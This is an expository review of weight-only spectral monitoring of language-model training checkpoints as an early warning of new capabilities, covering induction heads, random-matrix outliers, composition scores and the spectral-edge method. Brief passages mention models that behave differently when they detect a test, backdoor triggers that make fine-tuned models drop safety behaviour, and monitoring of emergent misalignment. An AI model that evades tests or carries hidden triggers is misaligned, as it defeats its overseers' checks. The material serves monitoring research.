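# Weight spectra as an early warning of new capabilities during training

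## What weight monitoring reads and what counts as a warning

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts a little at each step to reduce the network's prediction error, or loss. Developers of large language models save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Weight monitoring means computing statistics from these checkpoints alone, without running the model on any text. Its proponents hope these statistics could show a new capability forming before the model displays it.

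The hope of finding early warnings in the weights comes from a mismatch between loss and capabilities. Loss is an average over everything the model predicts and mostly falls smoothly, while a particular ability can appear suddenly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied this in Pythia, a family of openly released language models with 154 checkpoints per run. They used ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and looked for the point at which each model could first continue a repeated string of numbers. The probability on the correct number stayed near zero and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The step at which this happened varied between runs, and some of the smaller models had still not learned the task when training ended. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and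 Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that such breakthroughs happen throughout training but don't show in the loss because it combines every kind of progress into one number.

Capabilities may seem to appear suddenly partly because a pass-or-fail score can jump while the underlying probability of a correct answer rises steadily. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note this objection and offer a different explanation for the jumps seen as models get larger. They report that on some tasks, runs with different random seeds split into a group that fails and a group that succeeds, and the probability that a run succeeds changes smoothly with model size. They find the same pattern with continuous loss metrics. Under either explanation, the practical problem remains for anyone monitoring a single run, because that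 run has one seed and either acquires the ability or doesn't.

Testers can score a model on a task at every checkpoint, but a score near zero gives little indication of how close a jump in capability is, and tests exist only for capabilities that somebody thought to test. Testers can also examine the weights. Because the weights determine everything the model can do at a given checkpoint, a mechanism that is still forming must be present in them, though a simple statistic may not detect it.

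### Induction heads

Much of the research on this question uses the induction head as its example because researchers know in detail how it works. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers for each token. Every layer adds something to these vectors. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it scores that token and every earlier one, then adds information from the high-scoring tokens to the vector at that position.

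Suppose a text contains "red fox" and, some lines later, "red" again. A model with an induction head will predict "fox", and it needs two heads in different layers to do so. Researchers at Anthropic worked the mechanism out in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their series of interpretability articles, by taking apart a two-layer model:

1. A previous-token head in the earlier layer attends, at every position, to the token just before. At "fox" it therefore adds to the vector a trace that amounts to "the token before this one was red".
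2. At the second "red", the induction head in the later layer compares the current token with those traces. The best match is at "fox", because "fox" carries the trace of "red".
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token it has found into the current position, which raises the probability of "fox" as the next token.

The induction rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this to define an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises its probability. Induction is an easy case for testing a monitoring method because, unusually, it leaves a visible mark on the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues found a bump as the heads formed, and they add that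 many behaviours of interest, such as arithmetic, would be microscopic on that curve.

Different circuits can produce the same behaviour. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes an alternative in which the first head finds the earlier copy of "red" and passes on its position, and the second head uses that position to find the token after it. Anyone searching the weights for induction has to decide which of the two circuits to look for.

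Induction is of interest for early warning because a model could acquire the previous-token head some time before the induction head that depends on it, making the first head a precursor to the second. In a related experiment, Baherwani and colleagues recorded a model's attention patterns just after a jump in performance. They then forced the 16 most influential heads of the preceding checkpoint to use those patterns, and recovered most of the missing performance. So the rest of the machinery was largely in place one checkpoint early, and the attention patterns were the bottleneck. But the experiment required running the model on inputs, and it doesn't show whether the coming change was already detectable in the earlier checkpoint's weights.

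### Singular values, stable rank and the random bulk

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices, and a matrix turns one vector into another. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) turns the vector (1, 1, 0) into (3, 3, 0), which is three times as long. It leaves (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) unchanged. These three input vectors are at right angles to each other, and so are their outputs, so the stretching factors 3, 1 and 1 are the singular values of the matrix. Every matrix has such directions and stretching factors, and its spectrum is the list of its singular values from largest to smallest.

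All three directions matter here, so the matrix's ordinary rank is 3, but one matters much more than the others. Stable rank reflects this by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared one, which gives (9 + 1 + 1)/9 = 11/9, or about 1.22. Three equal singular values would give 3, and a single non-zero one would give 1. The numerator is easy to compute because the sum of the squared singular values always equals the sum of the squared entries, here 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 11. The square root of this sum is the Frobenius norm, a common measure of a matrix's overall size.

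The spectrum leaves out the directions. Swapping the first and third rows of the example matrix changes its output for almost every input, but its singular values are still 3, 1 and 1. A change in the spectrum can show that training has strengthened some direction in a matrix, but it can't by itself show what that direction is for.

Judging whether a singular value is large requires knowing what randomness alone would produce. Before training, the weights are random numbers, and the singular values of a big random matrix fill a continuous band, called the bulk. The bulk has a fairly sharp upper end, whose position depends on the shape of the matrix and the variance of its entries. If training adds one consistent pattern to the noise, it pushes a singular value above the bulk only if the pattern is strong enough. Random-matrix theory gives a formula for the required strength, and a singular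 value above the bulk is called an outlier. A monitor built on this idea compares successive checkpoints and raises an alarm when a new outlier appears.

Outlying singular values are easiest to count early in training, when most of the matrix is still noise. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), an analysis of Pythia checkpoints, reports that the entries of the attention input matrices shifted from a bell curve to a much heavier-tailed distribution around step 20,000 of roughly 140,000, while those of the attention output matrices stayed close to a bell curve. The singular values also drifted towards a power law, in which large values thin out gradually, so there may no longer be a clear edge from which to count outliers.

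### Three kinds of weight-only signal

A quantity is data-free, or weight-only, if it is computed from checkpoints alone, without inputs, activations (the numbers a model produces internally while it processes an input), gradients (the directions in which the loss would change fastest) or losses. Data-free signals fall into three families.

The simplest methods summarise the spectrum of one matrix from one checkpoint by its stable rank, largest singular value, number of outliers or tail shape. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) gives an example from a transformer trained on strings of balanced brackets. (Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a model has fitted its training data.) At the start, the three largest singular values of a query matrix, one of the matrices that set attention scores, were about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. By step 20,000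 of one run, the largest was about 1.24 and the second was below 0.001. The stable rank, counting only those three values, fell from about 2.9 to 1. In runs without weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, the three values stayed nearly equal. A change in the spectrum can therefore depend on a training setting as well as on what the model learns.

Monitoring single matrices has a further weakness in attention heads. A head's attention scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product. Doubling every entry of the query matrix and halving every entry of the key matrix therefore doubles the query matrix's singular values without changing the head's behavior. Li (2026) makes this argument in general form in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* and concludes that the product is the right thing to study.

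Products make up the second family. The query and key matrices of a head multiply to give its QK matrix, which determines how strongly the head attends from one token to another. Its value and output matrices multiply to give the OV matrix, which determines what the head adds once it has attended. The Transformer Circuits Thread uses these products to measure how far one head feeds another. For the link between a previous-token head and an induction head, the composition score is

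‖QK · OV‖ / (‖QK‖ × ‖OV‖),

where QK belongs to the later head, OV to the earlier one, and the bars denote the Frobenius norm. If the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head's keys ignore, the numerator is zero. The score can't exceed 1, because, as the LessWrong post *formalizing composition* points out, the norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms. Two unrelated heads still overlap by accident, by roughly one over the square root of the vector length (about 0.04 for vectors of 512 numbers), so the researchers subtract the score that random matrices of the same shape would get.

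This works well in finished models. For three induction heads in GPT-2 small, Li ranked every head in earlier layers by composition score, and the known previous-token head came first each time, out of 60, 60 and 72 candidates. Three induction heads in Pythia-410m gave the same result, with up to 176 candidates. Li's paper is a single-author preprint, but its result agrees with what the Transformer Circuits Thread found in its two-layer model. (The thread later corrected a software error in its original diagram of composition scores.) The ranking requires no data, but Li first identified the induction heads by running the models on repeated random tokens. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks the same score through training, again between heads whose eventual roles the researchers already knew.

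Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. According to a later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, attention scores in these models depend on positional information that is not in the vectors the QK matrix multiplies. Li found that this affects the weights. Across seven pretrained models, the strongest previous-token heads had markedly rotational QK matrices in the three rotary models and markedly non-rotational ones in the other four. A detector tuned to one design could therefore miss heads that do the same job in the other.

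The third family measures how the weights change between checkpoints. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, Xu (2026) subtracts each checkpoint from the next, writes each difference as one long row, and stacks ten or so successive rows into a matrix. Ten rows give ten singular values, however large the model. If training moves the weights persistently in a few directions and randomly in the rest, a few singular values will stand above the others. Xu divides each singular value by the next largest and places the boundary between signal and noise, the spectral edge, where this ratio is highest. In a 51-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the edge fell after the second value, with a peak ratio of about 1.75 averaged over four seeds.

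Any list of numbers has a largest ratio, so this rule always returns an edge, and the evidence has to come from how big the ratio is. Xu checked the second direction against a noise baseline, which it exceeded in every window. The standard random-matrix formula didn't work as a baseline because the noise values varied hundreds of times more than it predicts. In a second experiment, with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, Xu compared how closely each ratio tracked the loss on held-out text and chose to follow the third. The ratio is computed from the weights alone, but choosing which one to follow depended on data.

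Several similar methods fall outside the definition because they need input data. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a method for finding attention-head circuits from the spectra of each head's activations, which requires choosing text and running the model on it. Kangaslahti and colleagues find hidden breakthroughs by splitting up changes in the loss, which also takes data. Other early-warning methods use the eigenvalues of a table of how losses on a set of examples fluctuate together. All of these may be "label-free", meaning nobody supplies correct answers, and some are "spectral" in the full mathematical sense, but the inputs they use limit what they can detect.

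### From ranking models to raising an alarm

Researchers used weight spectra to assess models without data before they became interested in spectra as warnings. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed this approach into a practical guide to model quality, with a tool called WeightWatcher. In the main test, *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) examined hundreds of published models and fitted a power law to the tail of each weight matrix's spectrum. In a series of 19 image classifiers, a measure built from the fitted exponent and the largest eigenvalue accounted for 89% of the variation in reported test error. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports that simple weight statistics, also computed without input data, ranked small image networks by accuracy very well.

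A spectral statistic can rank trained models well if it tracks their average accuracy. To count as a warning, it must change before a particular new ability appears within a single training run. A statistic that ranks finished models perfectly could still change only after each new ability had appeared.

Judging whether an alarm came before a capability requires a date for the capability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) has the most careful definitions, though it is a single-author preprint and its own signal, a measure of previous-token attention, needs inputs, unlike weight monitoring. Howe defines the event as the first time a model's behaviour passes a fixed threshold. For induction, the threshold is an advantage of 2 nats (a factor of about seven in probability) on repeated sequences at two consecutive evaluations. Howe had earlier used a fraction of each run's own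 best score, but a single outlier late in one run broke that rule. The earlier rule was also unsuitable for live use, because a run's best score isn't known until the run ends.

Lead time is the time of the event minus the time of the alarm, measured in training steps or tokens. If a model learns induction at step 6,000 and the alarm fires at step 5,000, the lead time is 1,000 steps. An alarm at step 5,950 has a lead time of only 50 steps, which makes it a nowcast, a report of the change roughly as it happens. Detection is weaker, since it only establishes that a capability has formed, early or late. A forecast is stronger than either because it gives the capability's arrival time in advance, with a margin of error. Correlation is not enough to distinguish these cases, because a signal that always fires 50 steps before the event would put a set of runs in perfect order but leave no time to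 act.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives an example of a nowcast. Emergent misalignment is the spread of harmful behaviour beyond the narrow data used to fine-tune a model, and the monitor estimated its rate during fine-tuning. In the 24 runs where both the true and estimated rates crossed the danger line, 4 alarms came early, 16 came at the crossing and 4 came late, with a mean lead of 0.4 steps.

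A miss is a run in which the capability arrives with no alarm before it. (Howe counts only runs with no alarm at all as misses, and gives alarms that sound after the event a score of zero.) A false alarm is an alarm in a run where the capability never arrives. Such runs are hard to find, because a model that has not learned something by the end of training might have learned it with more. Howe therefore uses blocked runs, which are built so that the capability cannot form. To block induction, one can train on a language with no repetition, where an induction head would not improve predictions, or use a one-layer model, which lacks the second layer needed to complete the circuit.

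False-alarm rates should refer to whole runs, because rates per checkpoint can mislead in either direction. In the fine-tuning study, all five "false positives" were checkpoints flagged before their runs went on to cross the line, so they were early warnings even though they counted as errors. Conversely, a rule that errs on only 2% of checkpoints, applied to all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia run, would raise at least one false alarm in about 95% of runs if the errors were independent. They are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.

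A warning has to be judged on both its lead time and its false alarms, since either is easy to perfect alone. An alarm that sounds at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead, and one that waits for the capability to appear in tests is never false. A warning must therefore give a useful lead at a known false-alarm rate, with the threshold fixed before anyone sees the runs that test it. Howe caps the rate at 5% when choosing thresholds and requires at least five negative runs on each side of any split. Five is a low minimum, because zero alarms in five blocked runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 45%. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence takes 59 blocked runs without an alarm.

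How much lead is useful depends on what developers would do with it, but the spacing of checkpoints limits the shortest lead a study can demonstrate. The Pythia runs have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps after the first few hundred, so 1,000 steps is the shortest lead a study of them can show over that period. Signals computed from weight changes also average over past steps. For Xu's smaller model, each reading combines ten differences taken 200 steps apart, so it covers 2,000 steps of a 10,000-step run, and a direction that has just begun to form makes up a small part of that window.

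## The case for warning from weights alone

Weight monitoring, unlike a test, doesn't depend on somebody having thought of the capability in advance. A developer can compute the same singular values at every checkpoint, whatever the model is learning, and investigate when they change abruptly. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), a theoretical companion to the spectral-edge experiments, treats grokking and circuit formation as results of one process in the weight changes, and argues that the same equations hold for any differentiable model. If that is right, a monitor needs no list of worrying capabilities and no knowledge of the circuits behind them.

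Weight monitoring also spares developers from deciding when to test. Pythia models learn a given task at different points in different runs, though Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learn it earlier on average. They located these points by binary search, repeatedly checking the middle checkpoint of the range that contains the change. That takes about eight evaluations per task instead of 154, but it works only on a finished run. During a live run, testers must evaluate every task at every checkpoint or accept noticing some capabilities late.

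Tests can also mislead. A model may score well from memory if the questions have leaked into its training data, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Neither problem affects singular values, which are computed from the weights without running the model. A model could change them only by influencing its own training.

Research on fine-tuning gives some evidence that weights can reveal behaviour nobody thought to look for. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied models with backdoors, which are hidden trigger phrases that make a model drop its safety behaviour. Someone inspecting such a model doesn't know the trigger, so they have no triggered prompts to analyse. In one backdoored model, the main directions of variation in the activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when the analysis included 313 triggered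 prompts, but not when it included 10. Zhong and Raghunathan instead subtracted the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and, for two matrices in each layer, took the 20 strongest output directions of the difference. They flagged any input whose activations fell outside the normal range along one of those directions. Across nine setups, this caught 93% to 100% of triggered responses, with a false positive rate below 1%.

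The method found the directions from the weights alone, but detecting a trigger with them required running the model. It also depended on subtracting the original model's weights. Applied directly to the fine-tuned weights, it ranged from perfect detection to nearly random, depending on the model. These models had already learned their backdoors, so the experiment supports the idea that weights record new behaviour but doesn't show how early they could give a warning.

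### Why a spectrum should react at all

Take a large square weight matrix that starts as pure noise, with singular values filling the range from 0 to 2s. Suppose training adds a rank-one component, meaning a pattern that responds to a single input direction and writes to a single output direction. Call its strength t. The spectrum of the sum depends on whether t is larger than s:

- If t is at most s, the largest singular value stays at 2s, as if training had added nothing.
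- If t is larger than s, one singular value leaves the bulk and settles at t + s²/t.
- The squared overlap between the outlier's direction and the true one is then 1 − s²/t². It would be 1 if the two directions coincided and 0 if they were at right angles.

Mathematicians call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. With s = 1 the formulas give:

| Learned strength t | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the true direction |
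|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

Once t passes the threshold, the spectrum can show a learned component too small to find by looking at individual weights or at the matrix's overall size. In a matrix of side 10,000, a component of strength 1.5 changes a typical entry by about 1.5% of that entry's random size, and raises the sum of the squared entries by about 0.02%. It shows in the spectrum because all hundred million small changes line up with one pair of directions, while the noise doesn't line up with anything. The formula can also be used to calculate the learned strength from an outlier's position. For example, if s is 1, an outlier at 2.17 means the strength is about 1.5.

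If the component strengthens by 0.001 per step, it stays below the threshold for the first 1,000 steps, and the top of the spectrum looks the same as it would without any learning. At step 1,100, the outlier is only 0.009 above the bulk. The edge of a finite random matrix varies from one draw to the next by about 0.03 for a matrix of side 100 and about 0.001 for one of side 10,000, so the outlier would still be undetectable in the smaller matrix.

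Whether the outlier gives any warning depends on how strong the component must be before the model can use it. If the capability needs a strength of 3, the outlier appears up to 2,000 steps before the capability. If a strength of 0.9 is enough, the capability appears without an outlier. Random-matrix theory describes when a pattern becomes visible in the weights but not when it becomes useful, so it can't determine which case applies. The optimistic view therefore also assumes that capabilities generally depend on components well above the threshold or on precursors that cross it first.

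### How training pushes a component out of the noise

The calculation above puts the learned component in by hand. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can produce it, using a model that can be solved exactly. A "student" matrix starts as random noise and learns to imitate a "teacher" matrix that has a single direction. With unlimited data and plain gradient descent, each step moves the student a fixed fraction of the way towards the teacher, so a step size of 0.01 removes 1% of the remaining noise and 1% of the remaining distance to the target. The noise shrinks while the signal grows, and at some point the signal crosses the threshold.

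For a square matrix with initial noise s and step size ε, their formula for the crossing time becomes

crossing step = −ln(1 + s) / ln(1 − ε).

With s = 1 and ε = 0.01, the outlier appears at step 69. By then the student has learned half of the target, and the loss, which shrinks with the square of the remaining distance, has fallen by three quarters. The loss would have revealed the learning long before the outlier did. With a tenth of the initial noise, the outlier appears at about step 10, when the loss has fallen by only 18%. The same learning process can therefore produce an early or late signal, depending on the initial noise in the weights. The comparison with the loss favors loss monitoring in one respect, because the student has only one thing to learn. In a language model, one component may contribute almost nothing to the average loss.

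The solvable model assumes uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, a single direction to learn and gradient descent on unlimited data. Park and colleagues relax these assumptions one at a time. With nonlinear units they can solve only the first update, but their simulations show the same pattern over 75 steps. With several layers, their decomposition into signal and noise still works for the first layer but not for the others. With limited data, the outlier exists only within a range of step sizes, which narrows as the number of examples per input dimension falls. They also report that the pattern persists in deep networks trained on real data.

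They found that if the step size is too large, an outlier can appear after one update and then lose its alignment with the target as training continues, so an outlier doesn't always mean that something useful is forming. When no teacher is available for comparison, they judge whether an outlier is real by training from several random starts and checking that the leading directions agree. That works for small networks, but a developer training one very large model has only one run.

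Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, follow every singular value at once. They treat training as a continuous process with random noise from the choice of examples in each batch, and derive an equation for the k-th singular value of an m-by-n matrix:

dσₖ = [ −η uₖᵀGvₖ + ηD ( (m − n + 1)/(2σₖ) + Σⱼ σₖ/(σₖ² − σⱼ²) ) ] dt + √(2ηD) dβₖ

Here η is the learning rate, G the gradient, D the strength of the noise, uₖ and vₖ the output and input directions belonging to σₖ, and dβₖ a random kick. The first term is the effect of learning, which increases σₖ if stretching that direction more would lower the loss. The sum runs over all the other singular values and pushes neighbours apart. For a singular value of 2, a neighbour at 1 contributes 0.67 to the sum, while a neighbour at 1.99 contributes about 50.

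Random noise alone pushes nearly equal singular values apart, an effect called repulsion. Anyone who reads gaps in a spectrum as signs of learning therefore needs to know how large a gap noise would produce.

Olsen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on Shakespeare and two other kinds of network on images. Their histograms match the random prediction at the start, depart from it near the edge by batch 200, and show a lasting group of large values outside the bulk by batch 400. They also used the equation to forecast the eight largest singular values of one layer over 800 batches. The forecasts tracked the true values until about batch 300, then began to drift as the large values started to separate from the rest. They suspect the cause is the equation's assumption that noise is equally strong in every direction. The theory is thus least accurate at the stage that matters for a warning system.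 The forecasts also use gradients, so they need data as well as weights. The paper suggests monitoring the shift from a random spectrum to one with a tail as an indicator of learning progress, which is a weaker aim than warning of a particular capability.

### The spectral-edge algorithm

A weight matrix late in training contains the results of everything the model has learned so far, and a new component may be hard to pick out among the old ones. Xu's method avoids this by looking only at recent changes, stacked as rows in a window of the last W differences between checkpoints (W = 10 in the main experiments). The rows are as long as the parameter list, so the program never decomposes the stack directly. For each new checkpoint, it works as follows:

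1. Add the newest difference to the window and drop the oldest.
2. Multiply every pair of rows together, entry by entry, and add up the results. This gives a W-by-W table called the Gram matrix. Its diagonal holds the squared size of each change, and its other entries measure how far two changes point the same way.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of this table and take their square roots. These are exactly the W singular values of the full stack of rows.
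4. Find the largest ratio between successive singular values, which marks the spectral edge, and compare it with the ratio in earlier windows.

If ten successive changes are equally large and at right angles to one another, all ten singular values are equal and every ratio is 1. If instead every pair is slightly aligned, with a cosine of 0.1, the first ratio rises to 1.45 while the others stay at 1. Even a cosine of 0.02 raises the first ratio to 1.10. The method detects small but persistent agreement between changes that would look unrelated if compared two at a time.

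Xu explains why a ratio that moves away from 1 might give early warning of a capability. When two singular values are nearly equal, their directions are poorly defined and can rotate into each other from one window to the next, so updates don't build steadily along either. Once a gap opens, the Davis–Kahan theorem limits how fast the leading directions can rotate, and successive updates accumulate along a stable direction. On this account, a model that groks has been learning the general solution all along, but as one of several directions of similar strength, and test accuracy jumps when that direction separates from the others. Xu reports that changes in the gap came 600 to 1,700 steps before grokking in small models. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) adds that the singular values of the attention matrices changed with the same timing. The argument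 is strongest for grokking, where the loss gives little sign of the coming change. For GPT-2, Xu concedes that the method has no practical advantage over measuring the loss on held-out text.

In Xu's account, a newly opened direction improves the loss on held-out text only if the training and held-out gradients point the same way along it. Otherwise the model is memorising. Computing these gradients requires data, so a monitor that used only the weights could detect that a direction has opened but not whether it generalises.

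Xu also assumes that the changes contain a gap ratio much larger than 1, but the measured ratio in GPT-2 peaked at about 1.12 and averaged 1.08. The method further assumes that the leading directions change slowly within a window. Xu says this holds well for the strongest directions, less well at the edge and not at all below it, but a new capability would have to emerge from below the edge.

It is also unclear whether the edge separates signal from noise, as the experimental paper says, or strong signals from weaker ones, as the theory paper argues. The theory paper treats noise as negligible because the smallest singular value in the measured windows was 9 to 300 times the BBP threshold. But pure noise would also exceed the threshold. By the paper's own formulas, ten rows of random noise with 160 million entries each would have singular values about 65 times the threshold, because the size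 of a noise row grows with the square root of its length and the threshold grows only with the fourth root. So the comparison can't show that the weaker directions are signal, and the idea that a future capability is already present among them remains a conjecture.

Xu's two papers also disagree about where the largest ratio falls. The experimental paper places it second in the 51-million-parameter model and third in GPT-2. According to the theory paper, those are the positions of the ratios that best tracked the loss on held-out text, and the largest ratio was one place earlier in each model. A monitor that used the largest ratio would therefore use a different ratio from the one behind the published results.

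### What the computation costs

The spectral-edge method needs very little arithmetic, but it has to store the last W weight differences. For a model with 50 billion parameters at four bytes each, ten differences take up two terabytes. Xu reduces this by random projection. The program takes the dot product of each difference with d random vectors, stores only the d results, and computes the Gram matrix from those. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the projection roughly preserves the distances between the differences if d is large enough, and the d required doesn't depend on the size of the model. Xu recommends d = 10W, which is 100 numbers per checkpoint for a window of ten.

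Projection saves storage but takes more computation, since projecting a new difference takes a hundred full-length dot products, while comparing it directly with the ten in the window takes only ten. In the 51-million-parameter model with d = 100, the projected ratio differed from the exact one by 7.4% on average and by 20.2% in the worst case. The 5.7% given in the abstract is the average for GPT-2.

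These errors are large compared with the signal. Xu counts the edge as collapsed when the ratio falls below 1.20, and an error of 20.2% could turn a true ratio of 1.45 into 1.16. In GPT-2, where the peak ratio was about 1.13, an average error could lower it to 1.07 or raise it to 1.19, which is as much as the ratio moved during the whole experiment. Storing more numbers largely fixes this. With d = 1,000 in the smaller model, the average error was 2.5% and the worst was 6.4%, and a thousand numbers take up only about four kilobytes.

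Decomposing the weight matrices themselves takes more computation, but still little compared with training. A standard routine needs about (8/3)n³ operations to find the singular values of an n-by-n matrix, and roughly 20n³ to find the directions as well. A model with 50 billion parameters in 500 matrices, each 10,000 by 10,000, would need about 10¹⁵ operations per checkpoint for the values alone and 10¹⁶ with the directions. A processor that sustained 10¹² operations per second would take about 20 minutes to find the values alone and three hours to find both.

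Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large training runs, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. One full set of decompositions takes about one two-billionth of that, and a set for each of 1,000 checkpoints takes about one two-millionth. Processors run these decompositions less efficiently than they run training, but even if they were 100 times less efficient, the decompositions for all 1,000 checkpoints would use the equivalent of 0.005% of the training compute.

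Composition scores between attention heads also take little compute. A model with 100 layers of 100 heads has about 50 million pairs of heads in different layers. If the model's vectors have 10,000 numbers and each head works in 100 dimensions, scoring every pair once takes about 10¹⁶ operations, the same as the decompositions.

Random projection could also lengthen the lead time, which checkpoint spacing limits. The weights can be projected during training without saving a full copy, so a developer could record the projections every ten steps instead of every 200. A window of ten differences would then cover 100 steps of training rather than 2,000. However, noise from individual batches makes up more of each change over such short intervals, and Xu tested only the 200-step spacing in the two language models.

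## The case against, and the case for testing with chosen inputs

Spectra take little compute to calculate, but they are no use as an early warning if they change too late or if researchers can't tell from the change what is forming. Li argues that an attention head's spectral pattern forms in the weights during training as the head takes up its function, not beforehand. Howe argues for starting instead with a named capability, a precursor that researchers already understand, and inputs that exercise it.

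### Why weights might only record a capability

Training strengthens a component of a weight matrix when doing so lowers the loss, as the learning term in Olsen and colleagues' equation describes. A component strong enough to leave the bulk of the spectrum has therefore probably been useful for some time, and the model's behaviour may already show the ability that made it useful.

This argument does not cover precursors, because a previous-token head that forms early could change the weights detectably before induction appears. But in Li's analysis of Pythia checkpoints, the spectral pattern typical of previous-token heads appeared at the same time as the behaviour, not before it. When Li penalised small models for using particular spectral patterns, they learned induction in other ways. A monitor that looks for only one pattern could therefore miss the ability.

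### What a list of singular values leaves out

Rotating or reflecting a matrix's outputs never changes its singular values. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of MᵀM, and if R is a rotation or reflection, RᵀR is the identity, so

(RM)ᵀ(RM) = MᵀRᵀRM = MᵀM.

The same argument with MMᵀ covers rotations of the inputs. Two matrices can therefore have identical spectra and opposite effects. Take a toy model with three tokens, "red", "fox" and "hen", each with its own coordinate. These three OV matrices would make a head do quite different things:

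| OV matrix | Effect when the head attends to "fox" | Singular values | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Raises "fox" | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Negative identity | Lowers "fox" | 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Permutation (red → fox → hen → red) | Raises "hen" | 1, 1, 1 | 1, −0.5 ± 0.87i |

All three have a stable rank of 3 and the same Frobenius norm. The permutation is also a rotation by 120 degrees, so training could turn the first head into the third in small steps while every singular value stayed at 1.

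A real head's OV matrix can't be a full identity, because it acts on only as many dimensions as the head has (64 out of 768 in GPT-2 small). But the sign ambiguity occurs in practice. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer trained to continue sequences in which each vector is a fixed linear function of the previous one, plus a constant. One of its second-layer heads has a QK matrix close to the identity and an OV matrix close to the negative identity, so it attends to vectors similar to the current one and subtracts them. Flipping the sign of the OV matrix would make the head add them instead, without changing the singular values.

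To test how much heads learn beyond their singular values, Li compared each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small with random matrices that had the same singular values but random directions. Li used two measures of asymmetry, meaning how far the score for token A attending to token B differs from the score for B attending to A. In 141 heads, at least one measure was more than two standard deviations from the random average, so nearly every head had learned something that its singular values don't contain.

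### One head, many spectra

The separate query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, have a further problem. Doubling one and halving the other is only the simplest way to change both without changing the head. Multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix G and W_K by the inverse of G's transpose, and G cancels:

(G W_Q)ᵀ (G⁻ᵀ W_K) = W_Qᵀ Gᵀ G⁻ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K.

Suppose a head works in two dimensions and W_Q and W_K are both the identity, so each has a stable rank of 2. If G stretches the first dimension tenfold, the singular values become 10 and 1 for W_Q, and 1 and 0.1 for W_K. Each matrix now has a stable rank of 1.01. A monitor tracking either matrix would record a collapse from two directions to about one, even though the head's behaviour hadn't changed. The value and output matrices can also change in this way without affecting the head's behaviour.

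Anything computed from the QK and OV products stays the same under these changes to the weights, including the products' singular values, singular vectors and eigenvalues, and the composition scores between heads. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves a converse for grouped-query attention, a common design in which several query matrices share one key matrix and one value matrix. Under conditions such as full rank, any two sets of weights that compute the same function have the same QK and OV products. So a monitor that uses only the products loses no information about the layer's function.

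In rotary models, the position-dependent rotation rules out most choices of G, although plain rescaling still works (Kim, 2026, *Same Function, Different Gradients*). The product alone also doesn't fully describe what a rotary head does. Li trained rotary heads with almost perfectly symmetric products that still attended to the previous token, using the rotation to distinguish earlier positions from later ones.

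The mismatch between paired matrices in real models is modest. Kim examined eight public models and found that balancing each pair required multiplying one matrix, and dividing the other, by a factor between 0.837 and 1.077. A factor of 0.837 implies that one matrix had about 1.4 times the norm of the other. Kim's concern is gradient-based scores, which larger rescalings can badly distort. In one text classifier, a rescaling that left every prediction unchanged altered 4 of the 22 heads chosen for removal by gradient size. The two pruned models scored 94.84% and 50.92%.

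Weight decay removes much of this freedom over time. It penalises the squared size of both matrices. Among all pairs with the same product, balanced pairs have the smallest penalty. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that the imbalance shrinks exponentially when gradient steps are very small. At balance, each matrix's singular values are the square roots of the product's. If the product has singular values 9, 4 and 1, then W_Q and W_K each have 3, 2 and 1, so the choice of matrix to monitor hardly matters.

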